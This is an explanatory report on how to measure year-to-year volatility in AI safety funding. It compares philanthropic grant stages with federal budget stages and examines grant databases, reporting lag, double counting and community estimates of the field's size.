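# Measuring year-to-year volatility of AI safety funding

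## What is being measured

AI safety funding is money spent to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of it or using it to cause mass casualties. It pays for technical research, policy work, security, and training for people who want to enter the field. The question here is how much the available money changes from year to year, and whether it changes more than the money for a program funded by the US Congress. No official body keeps accounts for the field, so any answer depends on which records one adds up and when one counts each dollar.

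AI safety funding comes from four kinds of source. Philanthropic funds employ staff or outside advisers to choose grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders by a grantmaking platform, the largest of these funds is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Private donors give directly to an organisation, sometimes only once, and do not have to disclose the gift. Governments pay through research agencies and through bodies of their own. AI companies pay the salaries and computing bills of their own safety teams, so this spending usually involves no grant.

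These sources overlap. The National Science Foundation, a US research agency, announced $20m for AI safety research across 2023 and 2024, but $5m of that came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to the agency's program counts that $5m twice. Money is also counted twice when one fund gives it to another, which then grants it to someone else.

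### The path of a grant dollar

Donors often announce philanthropic money first as a pledge, a public promise that may not be binding. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has pledged $25bn for health research and for "AI resilience", its term for limiting the technology's risks. When The Hill published *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, the foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1bn within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). Some pledges are never paid. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund the money seems never to have been granted, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

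In the next stage, the funder commits to a grant by approving it for a particular recipient, often for several years. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes two approvals. Senior staff first approve the grant conditionally, then a legally separate partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, does due diligence and approves it formally. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed the first approval received money, so for this funder it hardly matters which approval one counts.

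Accountants distinguish a pledge from a commitment by whether the funder has chosen a recipient. If a foundation's board votes on December 31 to award $1m but has not yet chosen who will get it, the foundation records no grant expense that day, according to PwC's *The basic accounting*. Once it promises the money to a known recipient without conditions, it records the whole sum. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Why the Distinction Matters* gives the example of a $500,000 grant payable over several years, which generally counts as an expense of the year in which the foundation commits it, although accountants discount the later instalments. The funder often cannot back out, because many US states treat such a promise as legally binding, according to the Council on Foundations' *Multi-Year Grants*.

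Disbursement, the actual payment, can follow approval quickly. In 2024 the median wait at Coefficient Giving between approval and payment was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities and 76 days for universities abroad. The longer wait is enough to push a November approval into the next year's payments. The recipient then spends the money, which may take years even if it arrived all at once. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, most awards have a termination date by which the recipient must have spent the money or signed contracts for it. A recipient with a restricted grant has to return what is left or ask for an extension.

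A funding figure can differ several-fold depending on whether it counts money announced, approved, or disbursed. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815m of grant commitments across all its programs, approved agreements worth more than $750m, and disbursed nearly $200m, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting relayed by Manifund. Only part of this money is for AI safety. Grants can also be reclaimed after they are paid. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to a cryptocurrency exchange, made AI safety grants in 2022 until the exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of money paid after August 11 had to return it.

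### The path of a federal dollar

Federal funding starts as a request in the President's budget, which is normally due by the first Monday in February, about eight months before the fiscal year begins. Congress can accept the requested amount, change it or drop the program. Congress then votes on budget authority, an agency's legal power to commit money, which it usually grants in an appropriations act. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) stresses that Congress does not vote directly on the amount an agency will spend.

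The agency next incurs an obligation, a binding agreement to pay, for instance by signing a contract or awarding a grant. An outlay is the payment itself. The Congressional Budget Office gives the example of an agency depositing grant money in a recipient's account.

Much, but not all, of the money moves through these stages in a single year. The 2027 budget proposes $8,346bn of new authority and expects the government to pay out $6,526bn of that, or 78%, during the year. The share is probably lower for a research program. Benefits such as Social Security and Medicare make up much of the total, and most of that money goes out in the year the authority is granted, whereas Congress gives some research projects several years to commit theirs. Congress can also change the authority after the vote by adding a supplemental appropriation or canceling part of an earlier one, as it did with $9.4bn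 in 2025.

The two paths line up roughly as follows.

| Philanthropy | Federal program | Position of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | President's request | Has heard an intention |
| Internal budget for the year | Appropriation (budget authority) | Money exists for the purpose, but may have no named recipient |
| Commitment | Obligation | Has a promise |
| Disbursement | Outlay | Has the cash |
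| Spending by the recipient | Spending by the recipient | Pays staff and suppliers |

The first row is the loosest match, because a donor controls the money being pledged, while a President does not control the money being requested. In the second row, the closest equivalent to an appropriation is the board's vote on December 31 to set aside a sum for grants before choosing the recipients. Accountants do not count that vote, but the amount Congress appropriates is the main figure reported for a federal program.

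### How a mismatch creates jumps

Suppose a philanthropy and a federal agency each support a laboratory that costs $1m a year to run. Each funder awards $3m every third year and pays it in equal yearly instalments. Over six years, the philanthropy's commitments are $3m, $0, $0, $3m, $0, $0, while the agency's outlays are $1m every year. Comparing these two series makes the philanthropy's funding look much more volatile, although both laboratories receive the same amount each year. Comparing the philanthropy's commitments with the agency's obligations, or its disbursements with the agency's outlays, removes the difference.

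The way grants are assigned to years matters because AI safety grants are often large and cover several years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes the yearly jumps in Open Philanthropy's totals to multi-year awards, such as $11m over five years to CHAI, an academic research centre, all of which is counted in 2021. More recent grants are larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Award-date counting, which records a whole grant in the year it is approved, puts at least $138m into 2026 for these two alone. Spreading each grant evenly over its term gives about $58m a year while both are running. The jumps caused by award-date counting would mostly average out across several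 hundred small grants with staggered renewals, but they average out much less when a few awards make up a large part of the year's total.

Foreign aid statistics also depend on whether they count commitments or payments. Under the rules quoted in the OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022), donors record the full amount of a multi-year commitment in the year they sign it. The rules include a warning against comparing one year's commitments directly with the same year's disbursements, because the payments may belong to commitments from earlier years. A rise in commitments therefore takes a few years to show up in payments. The OECD also found that donors define "commitment" differently. Denmark means a signed, legally binding agreement, Australia mostly means its budget for disbursements, and some countries include political pledges. Reporting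 varies among private foundations too. The Hilton Foundation, for example, lists its grants by payment activity, so a single award can appear under several years.

Federal series can also jump from year to year because of how agencies request money. An agency usually requests running costs one year at a time, which keeps budget authority fairly smooth. For a major purchase or building, it generally has to request enough in the first year to complete a usable part of the project, even if the payments take years. A large construction project can therefore cause a spike in budget authority that doesn't appear in outlays.

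### Growth, swings and uncertainty

People use "volatility" for three different things, and a short invented series can separate them.

If a field receives $100m, then $200m, then $400m in successive years, its funding is growing at a steady rate. A measure that ignores this trend would make the field look highly unstable.

If annual funding goes from $100m to $160m and back to $100m, it rises by 60% and then falls by 37.5%, ending where it began. These swings around a flat trend are volatility in the strict sense.

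In the third series, funding is $100m in each of the three years, but each December the recipients thought the funder was as likely as not to stop. The recorded amounts don't vary, yet the recipients couldn't plan because they were uncertain about next year's money. Volatility can also occur without this uncertainty. If the funder had published the $100m, $160m, $100m schedule in advance and kept to it, the recipients would have known about the large swings before they happened.

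Research on foreign aid measures volatility and predictability separately. In *Volatility of Development Aid*, Bulíř and Hamann (2007) studied aid to 76 countries between 1975 and 2003. To measure volatility, they removed the trend from each country's aid and from its government's own revenue, then compared the size of the remaining swings. To measure predictability, they compared lenders' long-term loan commitments with what the lenders paid. In 2000–03, the payments fell about a third short. Their earlier article, *Aid Volatility* (2003), found that donors' commitments carried very little information about the aid that followed, or none that was statistically significant.

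Coefficient Giving has funded nearly everything it approves, which suggests that the uncertainty in AI safety funding is mainly about how much a funder will approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, expected to distribute $14m to $28m in its main 2026 round but recommended $63m. A second donor, Moskovitz, had joined the round, but Tallinn's share alone was $34m, above the top of the expected range.

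Federal programs can have the opposite pattern, in which their funding changes little but they wait a long time to learn the amount. Since 1977 Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills on time for only three fiscal years, 1989, 1995 and 1997. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically holds agencies at the previous year's level. A program may therefore spend months not knowing its budget and then receive almost the same amount as before, and a yearly funding series does not show this uncertainty.

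### Years and prices

Philanthropic totals mostly follow the calendar year. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so a grant approved in November 2025 belongs to calendar 2025 but to fiscal 2026. If an itemised list gives a date for each grant, one can re-sort the grants into either kind of year. If only yearly totals are available, leaving the three-month offset alone probably distorts the swings less than building a fiscal year from a quarter of one calendar year and three quarters of the next. Building it that way averages adjacent years, which shrinks the swings. For example, calendar-year totals of $100m, $200m and $100m become fiscal-year totals of $175m and $125m.

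Inflation matters less for the grants than for federal budgets. If prices rise 3% every year, adjusting for inflation lowers each year's growth by about the same amount, so the swings stay about the same size. They change only when the inflation rate changes, and then by a few percentage points. That is minor for a funder whose giving doubles, but it could be most of the movement in an agency budget that barely changes. *Budget Authority Data Codebook* (Jones and Koski, 2017) documents a dataset of federal budgets back to fiscal 1947 that tracks yearly change in budget authority after adjusting for prices. A fair comparison would adjust the grants with the same price index.

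### Where AI safety stops

Every total also depends on what its compiler counts as AI safety. The narrowest definition covers only technical research on controlling advanced systems, while wider ones add policy, computer security, and training or career grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* concentrates on research against risks from advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. It values university research at anywhere from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected with effective altruism (the charity movement that provided much of the field's funding), to $64m a year with other academics included.

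Even for one funder in one year, there are several possible totals. The public list for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund adds up to $324m for 2025. Adding the list for its global catastrophic risks fund brings the total to $409m, the figure Manifund uses. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351m committed to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", meaning work to bring in and support more people. That description leaves out policy, but the amount is still higher than the total for the main AI fund's list. Manifund takes this as a sign that the public lists are incomplete, so some of the gap between the totals comes from missing records rather than differences in scope.

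Widening the boundary of what counts as AI safety funding changes the measured volatility only if the added categories grow at different rates from the rest. If the wider boundary adds 26% to every year's total, the growth rates stay the same. But suppose technical research receives $100m every year while policy grants go from $10m to $60m and back to $10m. The total for technical research alone is flat, while the total that includes policy grants rises by 45% and then falls back to its starting level.

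A boundary that shifts between years is worse, because it makes funding appear to change when it hasn't. Coefficient Giving's listed 2025 total for its catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97m to $85m in two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A compiler who used the $324m definition for one year and the $409m definition for the next would report 26% growth even if the funder had given the same amount in both years.

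## Grant databases and funders' own totals

Most estimates of yearly AI safety funding start from funders' lists of grants, which give each grant's recipient, amount and date. Funders publish these lists to show donors and applicants what they support, not to track funding across the field, so anyone who adds up a list has to settle several questions that it leaves open. Some funders also announce their own yearly totals, which can be far from the sum of their public entries. For the field's largest funder in 2024, the highest published figure is six times the lowest.

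### The main records

Coefficient Giving lists each fund's grants separately. The most relevant funds here are the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, its main AI fund, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists contain the vast majority of the grants each fund has made, and new grants usually appear within a few months. In rare cases, the organisation leaves a grant off the list because publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective. It also combines some similar grants into one entry, which may explain why Manifund found only 189 entries for the whole main AI fund in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone.

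The older version of the database had a larger gap. It generally left out grants advised for donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by the organisation's chief executive (Berger, 2025). Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and over $200m of a total just above $1bn, or about a fifth, across all causes in 2025. Coefficient's current description of its lists doesn't mention this exclusion, so it may have ended. If it still applies, the lists are missing a growing share of the money and understate growth.

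The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a table of recommended grants after each round. Recommendations come slightly before commitments, and SFF warns that some of the grants might not happen. Each round has two totals, which differ in how they treat Speculation Grants, the faster awards SFF makes between rounds. An organisation has sometimes already received more in Speculation Grants than the round recommends for it. SFF leaves that excess out of the "recommended" total but includes it in the total it expects to distribute. SFF's homepage also has a chart of yearly totals, which need not match either figure for a single round.

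EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with effective altruism, has a public database listing each grant's fund, recipient, purpose and amount paid. It holds only public grants, according to the launch post, *EA Funds has a public grants database*. Its AI grants came mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small awards to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. The database lists 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6m, but Manifund found a payout chart in the website's data with 823 grants worth $35.5m. The database is therefore missing about a seventh of the money, and the gap varies by year. Both records give $1,156,340 for 2025, but for 2026 the database has $0.69m and the chart $1.52m.

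The FTX Future Fund's website went offline after the bankruptcy, but a copy of its grant list survives. The copy gets no new entries and has no corrections for grants that the fund never paid or that recipients had to return.

Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, tries to combine all of these records. According to *Announcing Trace*, it began with $2.8bn of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By November 1 it had reached $3.5bn and more than 4,900 grants. Manifund lists 23 sources already in use, among them the four funders above, US tax filings, the UK government's AI Security Institute and recipients' own disclosures. Some of these overlap, so the total depends on how well the software matches duplicates. A gift from Jaan Tallinn, for instance, could reach Trace through SFF's tables, his own list of donations and the recipient.

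Trace also contains uncertain labels and estimated amounts. An AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. A wrong label on a large grant, such as one of $20m, would visibly change a year's total. Trace also includes rough estimates, marked as such, for funders that don't publish their grants. It lists $15m for 2025 and $25m for 2026 for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, but itemises only 9% of the fund's all-time total. Such estimates help measure the size of the field but are poor evidence of year-to-year swings, because rounded guesses may well vary less or more than the real payments. Anyone measuring volatility from Trace should run the calculation both with and without the estimates.

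Other combined databases can add their own errors. *EA Grants Database* announced one of them, and readers noticed that the smallest grants in it looked like parsing errors. The developer then fixed the problem.

### From a list to a yearly total

The first step is to decide which grants count as AI safety funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post from October 2024, takes a typical outsider's approach. It selects Open Philanthropy's grants under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and sorts them into policy and non-policy, in most cases by the grant's name alone. A commenter pointed out that this misses a lot of training and recruitment for technical work, which Open Philanthropy kept under a separate heading, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

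Open Philanthropy filed its July 2024 grant to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) under capacity building, so filtering by the AI heading omits it. Almost any definition of AI safety funding would include the grant, because ARENA teaches engineers the skills for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

SFF's lists have to be sorted by cause, because they include non-AI grants and some recipients work on several causes. One outside reader of the 2025 recommendations counted $28.2m for organisations that clearly worked on AI, or $30.6m including the mixed ones. The midpoint, $29.4m, is about 86% of the round.

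The choice between counting a grant in full in the year it is awarded and spreading it over its term makes a large difference for awards like those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. Spreading requires a start date and a length for every grant, which most lists don't supply. Suppose Epoch's $68m over three years runs from October 1, 2026. Spread by month, it puts $5.7m into 2026, $22.7m into each of 2027 and 2028, and $17m into 2029. If it had started in January 2026, that year would get four times as much.

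A spread series is also too low in its first years, which lack money from grants made before the list begins, and in its latest years, which lack money from grants not yet approved. Spreading also hides a funder's decision to stop. If Coefficient made no further grants after 2026, the spread series would still show Epoch with $22.7m in 2028. That figure would correctly show what Epoch has to spend, but not how much Coefficient is approving.

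Some of the jump remains under either method. Coefficient Giving says Epoch's renewal is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, so that earlier support was less than $34m, or less than $8.5m a year. Even if the new grant is spread over its term, annual support grows more than two and a half times.

The third step is to remove double counting. In 2023 the LTFF granted $6.67m and received $3.1m from Open Philanthropy. Adding the two lists counts $9.77m, although only $6.67m went on to projects. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deletes Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF and keeps everything the LTFF paid out. A compiler could instead keep the $3.1m and delete the matching part of the LTFF's grants. The total over many years should be about the same, but some money can be counted in a different year, since the LTFF may hold it for some months before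 granting it.

Deleting from the smaller fund is harder to do correctly. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of effective altruism grants across all causes, describes an earlier compiler's handling of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy also supported. That compiler seems to have removed every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy as a donor, including any money that other donors gave to those grants.

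Chains of regranting became longer in 2026. When the LTFF closed, it put around $2m into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that runs grant rounds for several donors, and about $0.9m into its own successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Anyone who adds the LTFF's final payments to all the grants made by these two recipients will count up to $2.9m twice. A larger risk of double counting involves Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient and also provided $29m of SFF's 2026 round. If Coefficient's total for the year includes that $29m, adding the Coefficient and SFF totals together counts it twice.

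Currency conversion is the simplest step. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a page in a public collection of grant records, lists the £245,895 ARENA grant as approximately $318,272 at the time of conversion, or about $1.29 to the pound. Converting old grants at today's rate changes past totals whenever the exchange rate moves, so it is better to use the rate on each grant's own date. This is still imperfect for a grant of several years in a foreign currency, since the recipient may receive later instalments at other rates. Few of the large awards are in foreign currencies, though, and I expect the effect on the yearly total to be small.

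The last step is to decide how to treat grants that aren't in any list. The most important case is the $160m that Coefficient approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, equal to two-thirds of the main AI fund's listed total for 2026, and on November 1 it was still not on the public list. A compiler can leave such a grant out and call the total a minimum, or add it from the announcement. Adding it seems better for a grant this size, as long as the compiler checks later whether the funder has published an entry, to avoid counting the grant twice.

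Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, lists a second group of 21 AI safety projects without a total or an award date. Manifund dated the awards to early 2026 from two universities' announcements, so it left them out of its 2025 figure, but their value can still only be guessed.

### Why the latest year looks low

On November 1, 2026, Coefficient's two lists showed $287m for 2026, 30% less than the $409m for 2025, but the 2026 figure was incomplete. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352m to AI work in August alone. Besides the Resolution grant, Manifund found two others missing: the Redwood award of more than $70m, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these three grants brings the 2026 total to at least $527m, 29% above the 2025 figure.

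The fall is an effect of reporting lag. Recent grants haven't had time to reach the list, so the newest year's total is nearly always too low. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the funder normally asks recipients not to talk about a grant publicly until it has paid them, when it confirms that the grant is public. Some recipients want to make their own announcement first, which can add to the delay. Under the older system, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* also mentioned a backlog of pages waiting for publication. Other funders publish once a year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, released its list of 2025 grants in July 2026, so a total compiled that spring would have been missing all $7.08m.

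Recorded totals for past periods also keep changing. In an edition from summer 2026, Manifund counted 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, worth about $400m. By November it counted 232, worth $409m, even though the catastrophic-risk fund's share had dropped by $12m. In the second half of October, EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter of 2026 to its database, which more than doubled the LTFF's recorded total for the year.

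*Historical EA funding data* shows how easily incomplete grant records can lead to a wrong conclusion. To estimate 2025 totals, its author judged how much of the year each funder's records covered and scaled them up to a full year. GiveWell's grants looked complete to the end of June, so the author doubled them. The resulting estimates suggested that effective altruism funding had declined steadily since 2022. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell itself expected to grant $350m that year, $155m more than the estimate. Another suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding better data, the author withdrew some of the original observations, including the overall decline.

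Doubling a half-year total assumes that grants arrive evenly and that the recorded half is complete, and neither assumption is safe when one month can contain $352m. It is better to leave out the latest year, or to save a copy of the database at a fixed point after each year ends, say twelve months, and take that year's total from it. These totals will still miss some grants, but they will miss a similar share each year if the funder's publishing habits stay the same.

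### Coefficient's total for 2024

There are at least five published figures for what Coefficient, then still called Open Philanthropy, gave to AI safety in 2024.

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28m | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, October 2024 | Grants listed so far under the AI heading, without policy |
| $46m | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical AI safety |
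| About $50m | Berger, March 2025 | Technical AI safety research |
| $63.6m | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, January 2025 update | AI safety grants found in the public database |
| $168m | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The $28m and the funder's own $46m to $50m both cover technical work, so most of the difference is probably due to timing. The October count lacked the last months of the year and any earlier grants that hadn't yet appeared. These gaps affect the post's conclusion that technical funding, excluding tests of what AI systems can do, had fallen by more than 80% since 2022, from $62.1m to a projected $10.8m. Berger later put spending on such tests at roughly $25m. Subtracting that from the full-year total leaves $21m to $25m for other technical work, which would make the fall about 60% to 66%. The categories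 may not match exactly, but the decline looks real, though considerably smaller than it seemed in October.

The higher figure of $63.6m is harder to trace. The database listed policy grants under AI, and the outside count probably included at least some of them, while the funder's technical total would not.

Most of the gap between the database total and $168m must come from differences in which grants count as AI safety. If technical safety was $46m, then security and fieldbuilding made up the other $122m, and much of the fieldbuilding was listed under capacity building, which AI filters miss. Money from other donors explains part of the rest. If they funded 15% of the AI grants, as they did for the organisation as a whole, about $25m would be missing from the database. The true amount is probably lower, because much of the outside money in 2024 went to a new fund against lead poisoning.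 Late and unpublished grants also contribute an amount that can't be determined from public sources.

Coefficient reports $351m for 2025, up 109% from $168m on the same basis in 2024. Technical safety alone rose 241%, from $46m to $157m, while security and fieldbuilding together rose 59%. Each growth rate is correct for the categories it covers. But comparing the outside count of $63.6m for 2024 with Manifund's $409m for 2025 makes funding appear to have grown more than sixfold, when it roughly doubled by Coefficient's own consistent figures.

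In March 2026 the chief executive warned in a letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might put their time into creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. By September the organisation planned over $1bn of AI giving for 2026, nearly three times the 2025 amount. Even the funder couldn't predict its own total well six months earlier, so the $1bn should stay out of a historical series until the year is over.

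Coefficient's own totals are the best available for recent years, since they include grants that the lists omit and use the same definition of what counts throughout. However, outsiders can't check them grant by grant, and they cover only 2024 onwards. For earlier years a compiler has to use the database, so the series will have a break where the source changes.

### SFF's total for 2024

SFF's homepage lists $41m for 2024. The outside compiler who arrived at $63.6m for Open Philanthropy counted $13.2m of AI safety grants from SFF, less than a third of the homepage figure.

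The outside count started from SFF's main round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts that round at $19.86m, with $19.01m in recommendations and $0.85m in earlier Speculation Grants. Restricting the count to AI safety removed $6.7m, which explains that much of the gap. The remaining $21m of the gap lies outside the main round. Part of it is probably a separate $4.1m round for safety mechanisms built into computer chips, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Another part is probably a $4m grant to Safe AI for Humanity, which Longterm Wiki's *General support of Safe AI for Humanity* attributes to a different SFF program. About $13m is still unexplained. Both of the identified items are for AI safety, so the outside count of $13.2m is too low even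 by its own definition.

A compiler who adds the chip round in full could count $1m twice, because that money came from the Future of Life Institute, whose grants may already be in the total.

Whether SFF's funding rose or fell from 2024 to 2025 depends on which total is used. The homepage chart shows a fall of about 15%, from $41m to $35m, while recommendations in the main rounds alone rose 81%, from $19.0m to $34.3m. The homepage figures are better here because they include money that SFF moved through a side program in 2024, which still reached its recipients. But the chart doesn't separate AI from other causes, and the AI share may have changed. Two compilers, who sorted the grants differently, put it at 66% of the 2024 main round and 86% of the 2025 one.

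### Announcements that overstate and understate

Sometimes the only figure available is what a funder promised, which can be more than it gave. The FTX Future Fund is the best-known example. By September 2022 it had promised about $160m in grants and investments across all its causes, including AI. An outside tally of its named AI safety grants comes to $18.7m, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates about $32m for February to August.

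Most of the difference between $160m and $32m is because the fund also supported work on pandemics and other subjects. The reason for the difference between $32m and $18.7m is less clear. The same overview gives about $20m for February to June, so the lower tally may be missing many of the summer's grants.

Neither figure is the amount that recipients kept. The $32m total stops at the beginning of August to exclude payments reclaimed in the bankruptcy, but it may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants it had listed. A compiler should subtract returned money when measuring payments and remove awards that fell through when measuring commitments. Using the original list without these adjustments overstates both 2022 funding and the fall into 2023. Funding did still fall, because the fund gave nothing after November 2022.

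The LTFF had a milder shortfall. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that it recommended $6.29m between May 2023 and March 2024 and paid out $5.36m, or 85%. Coefficient, the largest funder, pays out nearly all of what it approves, so the choice between counting approvals and counting payments matters more for small funds.

SFF's forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. Before each round, SFF publishes the range it expects to distribute, and in recent rounds it has always distributed more than the top of that range.

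| Round | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 main round | $5m–$15m | $19.9m |
| 2024 chip-mechanism round | $1m–$4m | $4.1m |
| 2025 main round | $10m–$20m | $34.3m |
| 2026 main round | $14m–$28m | $63.1m |

The 2025 forecast and result come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2026 round exceeded its forecast by the most. Its Freedom Track was forecast at $2m to $4m and ended at $31.2m.

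Using a forecast for the current year can therefore reverse the apparent trend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to grant $20m to $40m across all its 2026 rounds. Manifund's summer edition listed the midpoint, $30m, for 2026 and $35m for 2025, which looked like a 14% fall. SFF's homepage now shows $64m for 2026, an 83% rise from 2025. Multiplying the forecasts by a standard factor wouldn't solve this, because actual totals have exceeded the top of the forecast range by anywhere from 3% to 125%.

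The $64m isn't final either. SFF lowered the main round's recommendations by about $1.4m in the two weeks after announcing them, and it withdrew one grant. As of November 1, it had not yet published the results of three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each forecast at $2m to $4m. These rounds could raise SFF's total for the year by several million dollars while adding little or nothing to AI safety funding.

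## Community estimates of the field's size

People connected with AI safety and effective altruism have been estimating the field's total spending since 2017. Most covered one year or a short run of years, and nearly every compiler chose a new method. Their figures rise from $1.75m for 2014 to $566m for 2025. The field grew a great deal, but some of the largest jumps between figures come from changes in what the compilers counted.

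### Estimates for 2014 to 2024

The earliest count is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) from machine superintelligence. In 2014 nearly all of this work happened at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which together spent $1.75m. The total was $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some AI safety program. For 2017 the Centre forecast $10.5m, which it called a very loose guess. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later cited the 2017 figure as about $9m. This difference of about $1.5m lowers that year's growth from 60% to 37%.

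The Centre tried to count money in the year the work took place, not the year a funder announced the grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants in 2015. The Centre assumed that recipients spent none of this money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Counting by award date would have put all of it in 2015.

The Centre also included researchers at companies, estimating their cost at roughly $300,000 each per year. Under this method, a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI adds about ten times as much to the total as before. Several key researchers made such moves around 2016, so part of the recorded growth comes from higher cost estimates for people who were already in the field.

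*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that AI safety received $40m in 2019, about a tenth of all effective altruism funding. The author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 because they were uneven from year to year and often covered three years or more. He then guessed that other donors gave $30m a year to long-term causes and to effective altruism itself, and assigned some of that to AI. The estimate counts only donors who give explicitly under the banner of effective altruism, and it excludes company safety teams.

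Averaging makes sense for a snapshot, but it removes yearly changes. Yearly awards of $60m, $10m and $20m have the same average as three awards of $30m. The $40m figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the late 2010s, but it contains almost no information about whether 2019 was a good or bad year.

The only estimate for 2020 is a range. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that the world spent between $10m and $50m on reducing AI risk. The figure for the year before was $40m, so spending could have fallen by as much as 75% or risen by as much as 25%.

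Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, adds up grants listed in databases. For 2023 it counts about $46m from Open Philanthropy, $30m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3m from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80m in all. The last fund's figure assumes that two-thirds of its grants were for AI safety. Funding in McAleese's chart rises by about $13m a year on average, but individual years depend on a few large awards. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67m, more than six times the median of $257,000.

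The overview also lists sources outside the main funds, including company teams, universities and individual donors. Adding these brings the 2023 total to about $145m. That is probably too high, because $20m of it comes from two programs that companies announced in October and December 2023. The programs can't have paid out much by the end of the year, and Manifund reports that one of them, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025.

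Arithmetic errors can also affect the estimates. One reader built a table from the overview and a few other sources and first totalled it at $169m, but another reader noticed that the rows added up to $189m. The $20m error was larger than a typical year's growth in McAleese's chart.

McAleese's most consequential choice in the overview was to exclude from the chart a $665m cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The donation was roughly twice the total Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the time of the overview's count. The chart does include smaller cryptocurrency gifts of $25m to the same institute and about $15m to MIRI. The omission is defensible, since the institute spent far less than $665m that year. But anyone measuring money received rather than money granted onward would have to include the donation, and the 2021 total would then be far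 larger than that of any year around it.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

*Historical EA funding data*, from November 2025, covers all effective altruism causes. It first showed a decline in funding, which its author withdrew after readers supplied missing grants. In correcting the data for 2024 and 2025, he replaced Open Philanthropy's database totals with figures that include unpublished grants. He also added two organisations that direct donors' money, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. He left the earlier years on the old basis and warned that the new Open Philanthropy figures are "really not comparable with earlier years".

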